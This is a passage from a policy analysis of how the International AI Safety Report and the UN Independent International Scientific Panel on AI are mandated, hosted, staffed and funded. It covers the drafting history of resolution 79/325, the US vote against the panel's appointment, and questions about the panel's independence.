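Such close access also creates a difficulty, because the writers have to judge research by their host's staff. A writer who thought the institute's tests were poorly designed would have to say so in a publication that the institute helps to produce. Results from testers in other countries would reduce this problem.

The lack of a vote has already been useful in one case. In January 2025 the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* listed the United States as a backer of the report. A year later there were 29 nominating countries, down from 30, and the United States was not among them. The 2026 edition still came out in time for the summit.

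The report lost some legitimacy because the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, no longer has a nominee on the panel. Several of those companies did review the draft. China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda still take part.

### Dependence on one ministry

The UK AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat, changed direction in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. In a review of that year, the institute described a move to "a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". The other countries that support the Safety Report had no formal say in this. The institute is a directorate of a UK ministry, so ministers can rename it, change its priorities or cut its staff.

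The report's own scope narrowed a year later, when the 2026 edition dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. There is no published evidence that British officials asked for the change, although the report appears to have followed its host. Bengio gave other reasons, a long consultation and the wish to complement the UN Panel, and both are plausible. The 2026 edition also kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which are hardly security topics.

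Suspicion of this kind does harm even if it is unfounded. A critic can raise it just by pointing to the ministry that hosts the report. If the host had many member governments, the critic would have to explain how all of them had agreed to distort the report.

The government has tried to answer doubts about its influence over the report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the first full edition as free of industry and government influence over its content, and the 2026 edition gives the writers "full discretion" under the chair. These are good rules, but Britain drafted them and hosts the office that applies them, and no outside body checks whether everyone follows them.

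The host government's politics appear in the report, but separately from the science. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote a foreword that presents the report as a way to build trust and "enable adoption" of AI. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote another that stresses fair access to computing power and data. Readers can easily tell the forewords from the scientific assessment, and ministers who have signed a foreword may find it harder to disown the assessment.

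In January 2025 the British government said it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It set no deadline and did not say who would judge whether a home was suitable. The promise appears in the background notes to a web page and a press release, not in a treaty, so a future government could drop it without breaking any law, though this would do some damage to its reputation.

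British officials had hoped to settle the long-term arrangement earlier. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat was to explore options for reports after that year and aim to announce a plan before the first full edition. The arrangement announced with that edition was only temporary. The government said talks at the UN, among the safety institutes and in other forums would inform the long-term choice. Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, said the work "must be perpetuated in the long term in the general interest".

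An open-ended promise keeps the report going but also removes the pressure to find it a permanent home, since other governments get a yearly assessment and only have to nominate one expert. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 proposal for annual assessments of advanced AI also called for more participating countries, a wider range of data sources and a permanent institutional home, which the report still lacks more than two years later.

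### A mandate from a series of summits

The report takes its mandate from the AI summits, which have even less structure than the report. The series has moved from Bletchley to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and each host has chosen its own theme. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the series has no governing framework, no central secretariat and no system for checking whether governments keep their summit promises.

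The report's standing has varied with the summit's host. At Paris in February 2025, the organisers put discussion of the new report in "a back room", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Knott observes in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the closing statement, which 58 countries signed, did not mention the report. It had been published barely two weeks earlier, and many of the signatories had helped commission it.

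The report fared better at the New Delhi summit. Vaishnaw's foreword linked it to the summit, and Bengio, Clare and the British institute's director, Adam Beaumont, all discussed it there. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It wants to focus on international law, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host in 2028. Neither host is required to put the report on the agenda.

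In July 2026 the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, published *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a briefing on these problems. In it, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the summits have grown in scope and participation, but argue that informal governance, agendas set by the host and an "ad hoc secretariat" limit their long-term effect on policy. They recommend a two-track system of participation, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings, so that large public events do not crowd out work on the most advanced AI.

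The briefing updates a January 2025 memo of the same title, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which explains the two tracks in more detail. A core group would negotiate on advanced AI, with the major companies as observers. For this group, the memo suggests the European Union and 15 countries, including China and the United States. A second track, open to many more countries, would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. Summits would rotate between regions, and core members in each region would bid two years in advance to host.

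The memo compares three designs for the summits' secretariat. In the lightest, each host does most of the work with help from the previous and next hosts, as in the G20. In the second, a small core team stays on from one summit to the next, while hosts keep much of their freedom. The third is a permanent, independent office, which offers the most continuity but takes money and long negotiations to create. An international organisation such as the OECD could house this office, but governments outside that organisation, such as China's in the case of the OECD, might not trust it.

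A secretariat for the summits would have a different job from the Safety Report's secretariat, although one office could perhaps do both. The summit secretariat could help the report in modest ways, mainly by keeping a record of what governments had asked for, reserving time for the findings at each summit and telling the writers a year ahead when the next edition was due.

The Oxford briefing is well informed, but five of its 14 authors also worked on the 2026 edition of the Safety Report: Bengio, Prud'homme and Barry from the Montreal side, and two of the report's writers, Lucia Velasco and Stephen Casper. They have good reason to want a steadier summit series. This does not make their diagnosis wrong. Hickok and colleagues, who care more about civil society's place at the summits than about frontier AI, reached much the same view of the missing structure.

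Still, the report's survival depends less on the summits than the word "mandate" suggests. The Paris summit ignored the report, yet the team published two updates and another full edition within a year. The UK government provides the staff and most of the visible funding, whatever a summit decides. If the summit series faded, the report would lose an audience and its claim to speak to more than one government, but the team could keep publishing it.

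### What has been announced since February 2026

Web and news searches found no announcement since February 2026 of a third full edition, a new host or a handover date. The UK government's promise of January 2025 is still the latest official statement on the secretariat. The web page containing it is now marked "withdrawn", but only because the report has moved to its own website, where the government said future editions would appear.

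Bengio's position is also less formal than it looks. In January 2025 the government confirmed him as chair only "for 2025", but he also chaired the February 2026 edition, and he now co-chairs the UN Panel. In New Delhi he said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting", according to a second Digital Watch transcript, but this was a personal commitment with no date or budget.

He also suggested that scientists could use the report to set out several policy options and their likely consequences, without recommending one. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and a former White House science official, likewise saw a gap between the evidence and the decisions legislators have to make. Adding policy options would strain the present arrangement, because the rules forbid policy recommendations and a list of options from an office inside a British ministry would attract more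 suspicion than a review of research does.

Planning for the last edition started a year before publication. To publish a third edition in early 2027 on the same schedule, the team must have started work in early 2026 and should be close to finishing by now. The lack of public news could mean that the work is continuing quietly under the earlier promise, or that the report will come out less often.

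## What did the Global Digital Compact and the 2025 UN resolution set up?

The UN Panel is based on a resolution of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. That is a firmer basis than the Safety Report has, which is a promise in the notes to a British press release. Governments negotiated the resolution for more than seven months and argued mostly about how much control they should have over the scientists. The resolution gives them no power over the text of the panel's reports, but they can reconsider the whole arrangement from September 2027.

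### One sentence in the Compact

The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration that the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. In the Compact, governments promised both the panel and the Global Dialogue, and described the panel's work in a single sentence. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) restates the commitment as a panel that would "promote scientific understanding through evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and draw on existing research networks.

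This left open how many experts would sit on the panel, who would choose them and whom they would answer to. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead talks on these questions, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, held their first consultation on 17 January 2025 and circulated an outline, called the elements paper, six weeks later.

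The early plans were more ambitious than the final mandate. Under the elements paper, the panel would have scanned for future developments, given early warnings and started research on gaps in countries' ability to use AI. The zero draft, the first full text of the resolution, added the task of identifying "model biases" (clause reproduced in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments, ICC 2025). The Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together with China, wanted the panel to commission studies where evidence was missing.

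The final resolution provides only for a review of existing research. This hurts poorer countries most, because a review can report little about places few researchers have studied. European diplomats raised the same problem in June 2026, asking the panel's chairs how they gathered evidence on developing countries, "where data is scarcer" (European Union's *EU Statement* (2026)).

### How the drafts changed

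The negotiators produced a zero draft in March 2025 and at least four revisions before the Assembly adopted the resolution in August. They soon settled on 40 members for the panel, but kept changing the clauses on how to choose them, the panel's link to governments and the later review.

| Text (2025) | Members | Who chooses them | Link to governments | Review in 2027–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | 20 experts and 40 advisers | Secretary-General appoints the experts, Assembly elects the advisers | Findings go to the Dialogue | Required |
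| Revision 1, 15 May | 40 | A committee of 20; governments elect half of it | A government plenary, twice a year | Required |
| Revision 2, 4 June | 40 | Secretary-General proposes a closed list, Assembly appoints | One Assembly session a year | Required |
| Revision 3, 24 June | 40 | As before, but with an ordinary list and at most two people per nationality | Up to two sessions a year | Optional |
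| Revision 4, 17 July | 40 | As before, but at most two per affiliation and no mention of government nominations | Up to two sessions a year | Optional |
| Resolution, 26 August | 40 | Government nominations return; at most two per nationality or affiliation | Up to two sessions a year | Optional |

The zero draft proposed a panel with two tiers, an Expert Committee of 20 appointed by the Secretary-General and 40 members elected by governments in the General Assembly. The committee would have chosen the research topics, appointed the chairs of working groups and overseen every publication, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The 40 elected members would only have contributed to this work.

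Member states went through this draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). The next version dropped the two tiers and introduced a "Plenary on AI", a meeting of governments under the General Assembly. The Plenary would have discussed the panel's work, given the panel input and elected ten of the 20 people choosing the panel's members. The Secretary-General would have picked the other ten (CADE, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, 2025).

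The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* dropped the plenary, less than three weeks after its introduction, and also dropped the selection committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would propose a list of panel members that the Assembly could accept or reject but not alter, and the panel would hear governments' views once a year.

Few outside the richer states liked this version, but their reasons were opposed. The Group of 77 said it could not support the draft and insisted on the primacy of member states. Global Partners Digital, a British organisation that works on human rights and technology, thought states already had too much say. Its commentary, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), called the text "a clear regression" because it no longer included the independent selection committee.

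The United Nations' third revision, published three weeks later, moved closer to the developing countries' position. It doubled the maximum number of sessions with the Assembly, added a long paragraph on helping countries build their own AI capacity, made the review optional and required donors to make their contributions public. In March, the Group of 77 had asked for open funding and had seen no need for a high-level review. The drafts do not record who proposed each change, but the third revision looks like an attempt to regain the bloc's support.

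On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), in *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*, called the United Nations' fourth revision the "final draft" and put it under a silence procedure, meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. the next day. This revision no longer gave special consideration to government-nominated candidates. It also replaced the limit of two members per nationality with a limit of two per affiliation, so one country could have filled many seats through different universities.

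*ai governance cooperation* (2025) reproduces the UN's document list, which includes a fifth revision dated 1 August, so at least one government probably objected. The resolution the Assembly adopted restored the governments' nominations and kept both limits.

### The argument over government involvement

In March 2025 the Group of 77 proposed a structure similar to the IPCC's. Government representatives would form the plenary, and member states would elect the Bureau. Independent scientists, chosen on merit, would do the research in working groups. The group argued that balancing legitimacy with scientific credibility requires "clearly defined roles for member states and scientific experts".

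The panel's membership supports part of this argument. Maria Ressa, one of the panel's co-chairs, told the Assembly that its members come from 33 countries, so about 160 member states have nobody on it. In a plenary, each of them would have a seat. Ressa also said that developing countries understand best what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect (UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026)). A government in that position has good reason to want some influence over which questions the experts study.

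Oweke, the bloc's former negotiator, later described its demand as a "tenuous link" to governments. A plenary and an elected Bureau would have been a much stronger link. The bloc may have lowered its demands during the talks, or Oweke may be understating them.

The richer states feared that any such link would become a way to put pressure on the scientists. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the European Union's representative said the EU had "consistently prioritized" the panel's scientific independence (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). A year later in Geneva, a European Commission official said that governments were basing decisions about AI on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and that only independent evidence could give those decisions a sound basis (European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial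 Intelligence Governance* (2026)). If the same governments could shape the evidence, it would be of little use as a check on them.

This argument is serious, and the IPCC's troubles over its timetable support it. But the richer states also had less need of a plenary. They have more AI researchers and companies, and some have testing institutes, so their concerns reach an expert panel without a formal channel. *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Desmarais, 2026) counts 12 of the 40 members as coming from Europe, including Russia and Turkey.

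The plenary in the first revision was also weaker than the IPCC's. CADE's summary of the draft says it could discuss the work and offer input, but mentions no power to approve reports. The plenary's influence would have come mainly from its part in choosing the members, since a scientist who hoped for a second term might hesitate to offend it. A plenary that only discussed the work and had no part in appointments would have carried much less of this risk. The two Assembly sessions a year in the final text come close to that arrangement.

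Dropping the plenary left open who would write the AI panel's rules. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of governments decides how experts handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and settle disputes. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on such principles for the AI panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The 40 members therefore had to create their own procedures while they wrote their first report.

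They chose to work by consensus and formed seven working groups, whose drafts and meetings were open to every member. Ressa said that when 40 people must agree, they "build toward the center", so governments should read the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A consensus rule among scientists can weaken a text, just as a government plenary can.

### What the resolution provides

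The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they speak for themselves and not for a government or an employer.

The Secretary-General publishes the criteria and opens a call for candidates. Individuals can apply, and governments can nominate people, whose names must receive "due consideration". For the first panel, staff from ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the candidates (Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). The Secretary-General then recommends 40 people, balanced by region, sex and discipline, and the Assembly appoints them. UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. In the second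 revision, the negotiators had only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests.

The members elect the panel's chairs, and the Secretary-General staffs the panel from the UN's existing resources. Besides the annual report, the members can publish shorter thematic briefs whenever they think it necessary. The briefs are the panel's best way to keep up with AI between reports, though Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny.

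The co-chairs update the Assembly and "hear views" up to twice a year. Governments can question them but cannot give them instructions. At the first session, on 19 June 2026, the Group of 77 asked whether the coming report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", although the resolution rules out recommendations that prescribe policy. The European Union proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs, from cybersecurity to the labour market. It also asked how the panel, without overstepping its mandate, would tell governments that they needed to act. These requests put some pressure on the panel, but they were public, so anyone can check later whether the members gave in.

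The negotiators strengthened the exclusion of military AI from draft to draft, and in the final preamble it covers all the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital warned that the exclusion could leave out many systems with both civilian and military uses. The boundary is hard to draw, since a model that finds software flaws can help an army as well as a criminal. The panel's preliminary report covers cyberattacks, but it omits lethal autonomous weapons, as Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) notes.

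### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, which lasts up to two days each year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part. The agenda covers seven subjects, including safe AI systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights and open-source models. The experts present their annual report there, which gives them a fixed audience and deadline.

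Governments disagreed about what the meeting should produce. The first revision provided for a declaration on AI governance that the Assembly would adopt, the third for a full Assembly resolution, and the fourth for a declaration again. The final text mentions only "common understandings on priority areas", which governments will try to agree on through consultations after the second Dialogue's chairs take office. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls this the most significant change from the fourth revision. The change gave the panel some protection, because diplomats negotiating a formal declaration each time would have had a stronger motive to fight over the findings that supported it.

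### From consensus to a vote

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025 without asking for a vote. It could easily have asked for one, as it did at the same meeting for a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text.

Less than six months later, on 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Russia, China and America's European allies all voted in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states have no recorded vote.

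Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members (Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*).

The first objection, Lovelace's charge that the UN was trying "to regulate or stifle" AI, fits the panel poorly because the panel has no power to regulate anything. It applies better to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss how to govern AI, although nothing they agree there is binding.

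The complaint about selection has more substance. The resolution required the Secretary-General to publish the criteria for the call, but not to explain why 40 people succeeded and more than 2,500 did not, so a reader who suspects favouritism has little to check. Two of the 40 are American professors, however, so the United States was not excluded.

Ukraine abstained for a narrower reason. It supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Members must serve in a personal capacity, but that rule did not settle Ukraine's concern, and it will not settle similar concerns about members who work for governments or companies elsewhere.

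The vote showed that the consensus of 2025 had been weaker than it looked, but it did not change the panel's powers or membership. The Group of 77 and Mexico regretted that the United States had called the vote. The Group of 77 (2026) backed the Secretary-General's whole list, even though the panel lacked the government plenary that the bloc had wanted. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

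### How Geneva received the preliminary report

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed, and presented it at the first Global Dialogue on 6 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), 163 countries sent delegations and more than 3,000 people took part. A speaker at the opening had put the number of participants above 4,000 (UN Transcripts' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

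The report was scheduled for one hour in the plenary, directly after the opening ceremony, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The reception was friendly. The European Union said the findings had "already made an important contribution". *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026), from CUTS International, a research and advocacy group with Indian roots, described the presentation as the day's main policy event. The essay from Fudan University, in Shanghai, praised the report for treating developing countries as more than recipients of technology, and the panel for its openness about weak evidence on jobs, the environment and the effects of governance tools.

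Praise from supporters on the day is weak evidence that the report influenced anyone. The summary of the discussions by the Dialogue's chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, is a better guide to what governments took away. CADE lists its recurring themes as the divide between rich and poor countries, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. The panel had covered all of these. It had also warned that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking, but CADE's list does not include that subject. Governments seem to have most readily taken up the findings that matched what they already wanted to discuss.

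UN Secretary-General António Guterres put safety first among four priorities, followed by red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026). He also repeated a call to ban lethal autonomous weapons, a subject on which the UN's scientific panel cannot offer evidence. At a separate meeting in Geneva, civil society groups and others asked for clearer procedures and selection criteria, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

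### The review and the calendar to 2029

Under the resolution's last paragraph, the Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The review is scheduled for the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 and runs for a year.

The early drafts required the Assembly to review the panel. The final text makes the review optional, so governments can skip it, which protects a panel that is working well from a needless dispute. But the final text also expressly mentions the panel's "continuation", which the early drafts did not. A government that wants to close the panel or change its terms can point to this clause.

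If the Assembly takes no decision, the panel will probably continue, because the resolution sets no end date for it. The members' terms, however, end on 11 February 2029. The resolution doesn't say whether members can serve second terms, and it doesn't explicitly require another open call. Governments could treat the original selection procedure as applying to later rounds, but it would be safer to settle the matter during the review.

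| Date | What is due | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | A new Secretary-General takes office | The panel could gain or lose its most powerful supporter inside the UN |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, in New York | Governments see the first full annual report |
| Before the review | Consultations on "common understandings" about AI governance | Governments agree on a text, or carry their disputes into the review |
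| September 2027 to September 2028 | The Assembly's 82nd session, with the Compact's review | The Assembly renews, changes or ends the panel's terms, or leaves them alone |
| 2028 | Third Global Dialogue, in Geneva if the rotation holds | The panel presents its second full report, possibly while governments are debating its future |
| Late August 2028 | Latest start for choosing new members, at the pace of 2025–26 | A later start could leave the panel without members |
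| 11 February 2029 | All 40 terms end | The Assembly appoints new members, reappoints old ones or leaves a gap |

When the session opens, governments will have only two reports to judge the panel by, a preliminary one and a full one published about four months earlier. If they hold the review late in the session, they will also have the 2028 report, but less time to arrange the next round of appointments.

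The panel looks unlikely to be closed after a vote of 117 to 2. A renewed argument over government control is more probable. When the resolution passed, the Group of 77 warned that being flexible did not mean giving up its priorities, which included a "strong intergovernmental framework". With 134 of the 193 votes, the bloc could in principle have imposed a plenary in 2025, and it could try again. It chose consensus then, probably because a panel rejected by richer states would have struggled to get money and expertise. That reasoning still holds, but if the 2027 report offers little that developing countries can use, more of them may decide they need a formal say.

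All the members' terms also end on the same day, so an entirely new group appointed in February 2029 would have to learn the work and write a report within months, as the first group did in 2026. Governments could avoid this at the review by having the Assembly reappoint some members or replace only a third of the panel each year.

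## Who staffs and pays for the UN Panel, and is it independent of them?

The UN Panel depends on 21 staff lent by UN offices and agencies, and on money or in-kind help from three governments and a private fund. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any of these backers, and there is no public evidence that a backer has changed a finding. But the size of the gifts and the members' declared interests are not public, so outsiders have to take much of the panel's independence on trust.

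### Two paragraphs about money

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's founding resolution, sets out its sources of funding in two paragraphs. In paragraph 10, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" for the panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", using staff from across the UN system. In paragraph 11, it encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, and requires these contributions to be public. The only specific use it mentions for the contributions is travel for people from developing countries.

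The resolution gives the panel no money or posts of its own. The word "appropriate" lets the Secretary-General decide how many staff the panel needs. Companies may donate, so an AI developer could help pay for an assessment of its own products, as long as the gift was public.

### A new task without new money

The UN's regular budget sets how many posts and how much money each part of the Secretariat gets. When the General Assembly adds a task "within existing resources", both stay the same, so managers have to take staff time from other work or look for a donor.

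Governments handled another scientific panel, of 21 experts on the effects of nuclear war, differently. Under rule 153 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, the Secretary-General estimates what a resolution will cost before the Assembly votes on it. The United Nations' *Programme budget implications of draft resolution A/C.1/79/L.39* is the late 2024 estimate for the nuclear panel. The Assembly's budget committee considered it together with four other disarmament proposals. The United Nations put their combined cost at nearly $800,000 for 2025.

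Even so, a draft decision in the committee's records called for "every effort" to absorb $61,400 of the nuclear panel's costs, including $46,000 for information technology (United Nations). This meant paying them with money the Assembly had already approved for something else. If officials couldn't do this, they were to report the extra spending in that year's accounts. Unlike the nuclear panel's arrangements, the AI panel's resolution provides neither a known cost nor an accepted way to exceed it.

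The UN was short of money when the AI panel began. The Assembly had approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than for 2025, and member states had ended 2025 with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues. When the Secretary-General presented his 40 nominees in February, the South African journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease quoted paragraph 10 to him. Bryce-Pease pointed out that the UN was talking about running out of money in July, the month of the first Global Dialogue, and asked how the UN could support the panel.

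Guterres said in the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding". He also expected member states to pay their dues and to change the financial rules that make the UN return unspent money to them, even when the money went unspent because dues arrived late. Asked why he was confident that the United States would pay, he said that "obligations are obligations". About a week later, at the meeting that appointed the panel, the General Assembly also took note of arrears under Article 19 of the UN Charter (United Nations). Under that article, a state that owes two years' dues can lose its vote.

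None of this committed any money to the panel. The panel still published on time, though it saved on translation. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so a delegate who works in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish has only the summary. The budget may not be the only reason, since time was also short.

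### The people who run it

The report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ends with a list of the secretariat's 21 staff.

| Job | People | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's under-secretary-general for digital and emerging technologies |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
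| Editing and drafting | 3 | UN University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), the UN human rights office (2), the UN Industrial Development Organization (1), the Department of Peace Operations (1) |

According to Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, member states did not want to give this job to ODET alone. They wanted to draw on all the UN bodies that work on AI, which already meet in an inter-agency group. ODET is in charge of the resulting staff of 21. Gill and his office supply nine of them, including everyone who raises money, organises meetings or handles publicity, and the other 12 come from elsewhere in the UN system.

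A mixed staff prevents any single UN office from controlling the panel's support, but it brings in more organisations with a stake in the findings. ITU runs a yearly summit to promote useful applications of AI, and UNESCO has its own recommendation on AI ethics. In June 2026 Maria Ressa, a co-chair, told the General Assembly that the members had discussed a thematic brief on AI governance instruments and how well they work. UNESCO's recommendation would be an obvious subject for that brief, and three of the nine rapporteurs work for UNESCO. A rapporteur normally records a group's discussions and writes them up, and so can influence how a finding is worded.

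The three drafting staff have better protection. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains in a note to the list that they answer to the panel's members on the content and language of the texts, and to the UN University only on administrative matters. However, they must keep to the secretariat's timetable and share what they produce with it, so officials at ODET can see the drafts but have no right to change them. The note doesn't extend the same arrangement to the rapporteurs.

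Three drafters are very few for 40 authors with other jobs, and it is unclear how much of the text the staff wrote. At the June briefing, Britain's representative asked how panelists and non-panelists had shared the drafting (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). Ressa replied that drafting was collective and that any member could challenge the wording, but neither co-chair described what the staff had done. Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, reports that several members of its community also contributed to the report, but none of the 21 people on the list works at Mila.

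Staff time is probably the panel's largest expense. If we guess that each of the 21 people costs $200,000 a year and spends half their time on the panel, their work costs about $2.1 million a year. That is roughly ten times the cost of flying all 40 members to one meeting at the IPCC's rates. If these guesses are roughly right, the UN system supports the panel much more than its discussion of donors suggests, and a UN office could hurt the panel by giving its staff other work.

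The members' employers also contribute. A UN official told reporters in February that the members would receive no pay, according to a summary on Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. That fits the advisory body's original plan for a panel of volunteers. Bengio told the Assembly that most members had two or three panel meetings a week while writing the report. If each member gave it one working day a week, their combined time equalled that of eight full-time scientists, paid for largely by universities, research institutes and companies.

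### What the donors gave

The secretariat thanked its four donors, Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, for "financial and in-kind contributions". It gave no amounts, did not separate money from help in kind, and mentioned no conditions. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". Searches did not find any later donors or the terms of these four gifts.

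The UN has probably complied with the wording of the resolution. Paragraph 11 requires donors' contributions to be public without defining what that means, so a list of names could be enough. But the purpose was "full transparency", and a list of names does not show whether a donor paid for one dinner or for most of the year's travel. The IPCC, by contrast, publishes the exact amount of each donor's payments.

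Germany, Japan and Spain all have nationals on the panel, and the Japanese member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. This gives little reason for suspicion, because the UN lists the 40 members under 37 countries and these three would have strong candidates anyway. It is still a reason to publish the terms of the gifts.

The private donor's money comes from Pierre Omidyar, who made his fortune in technology as the founder of eBay. The panel's members warn in their report that a handful of rich countries and companies hold most of the power over AI, and Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that three high-income governments and a fund with technology money support this work. Such money is hard to avoid in the field. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has also received grants from the Omidyar Network, as its editors disclosed below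 the article.

The chairs now have to help with fundraising. Members met in person in Madrid in April 2026, settled the structure of the report and created a small editorial group with volunteers from every working group. Spain may have paid for the meeting, since it is a donor, but the report does not show which gifts paid for which expenses. Bengio told the Assembly in June that more such meetings were vital. "It's necessary to continue funding such initiatives, please," he said, according to UN Transcripts. The panel's evidence may reflect badly on the policies of the governments he was addressing. With a guaranteed travel budget, a chair would not have to ask them for money.

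### A new Secretary-General in January 2027

Guterres has been the panel's most prominent supporter. In his message to its first meeting, in March 2026, he recalled that when he raised AI in his first opening address to the General Assembly, in 2017, only two other world leaders had mentioned it (Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). His successor will take over while the panel is working on its first full report, due in May 2027.

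The General Assembly created the panel and appointed its members, so the new Secretary-General cannot dismiss them, edit their report or close the panel. But paragraph 10 leaves staffing to the Secretary-General. Twelve of the 21 staff, including all those from ODET, work in the UN Secretariat, which the Secretary-General heads. The new Secretary-General could replace Gill, merge ODET with another office to save money, or decide that "appropriate" support means fewer staff.

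The other nine staff are less exposed to this. UNESCO, ITU and the Industrial Development Organization lend six of them, and each has its own budget and governing body. The UN University employs the other three, who are the drafters, and has its own governing council. These organisations could withdraw their staff for their own reasons, but probably not all at once.

A new Secretary-General could also improve matters by proposing a few permanent posts for the panel in the UN's draft budget for 2028, which the Secretary-General prepares. Some governments would object that paragraph 10 rules this out, probably including the United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members. The new Secretary-General may prefer to wait for the Assembly's review of the panel, which could begin as early as September 2027.

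### Who can tell the members what to write

On paper, nobody can instruct the Panel's members. They are "experts on mission", a UN legal status for outsiders who carry out a task for the organisation. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions "from any Government or other source", according to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and UN regulations from 2002 govern their conduct. A 1946 convention also gives such experts legal immunity for what they say and write in the course of their mission, which could matter to a scientist whose government or employer dislikes a chapter.

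The UN says the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Guterres also told the members at their first meeting that they were independent of the UN. Oweke recalls that governments wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical help, but the UN says the secretariat's role includes "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". The members can decide how much of this support to request, but they are busy volunteers with a deadline and may ask for a lot.

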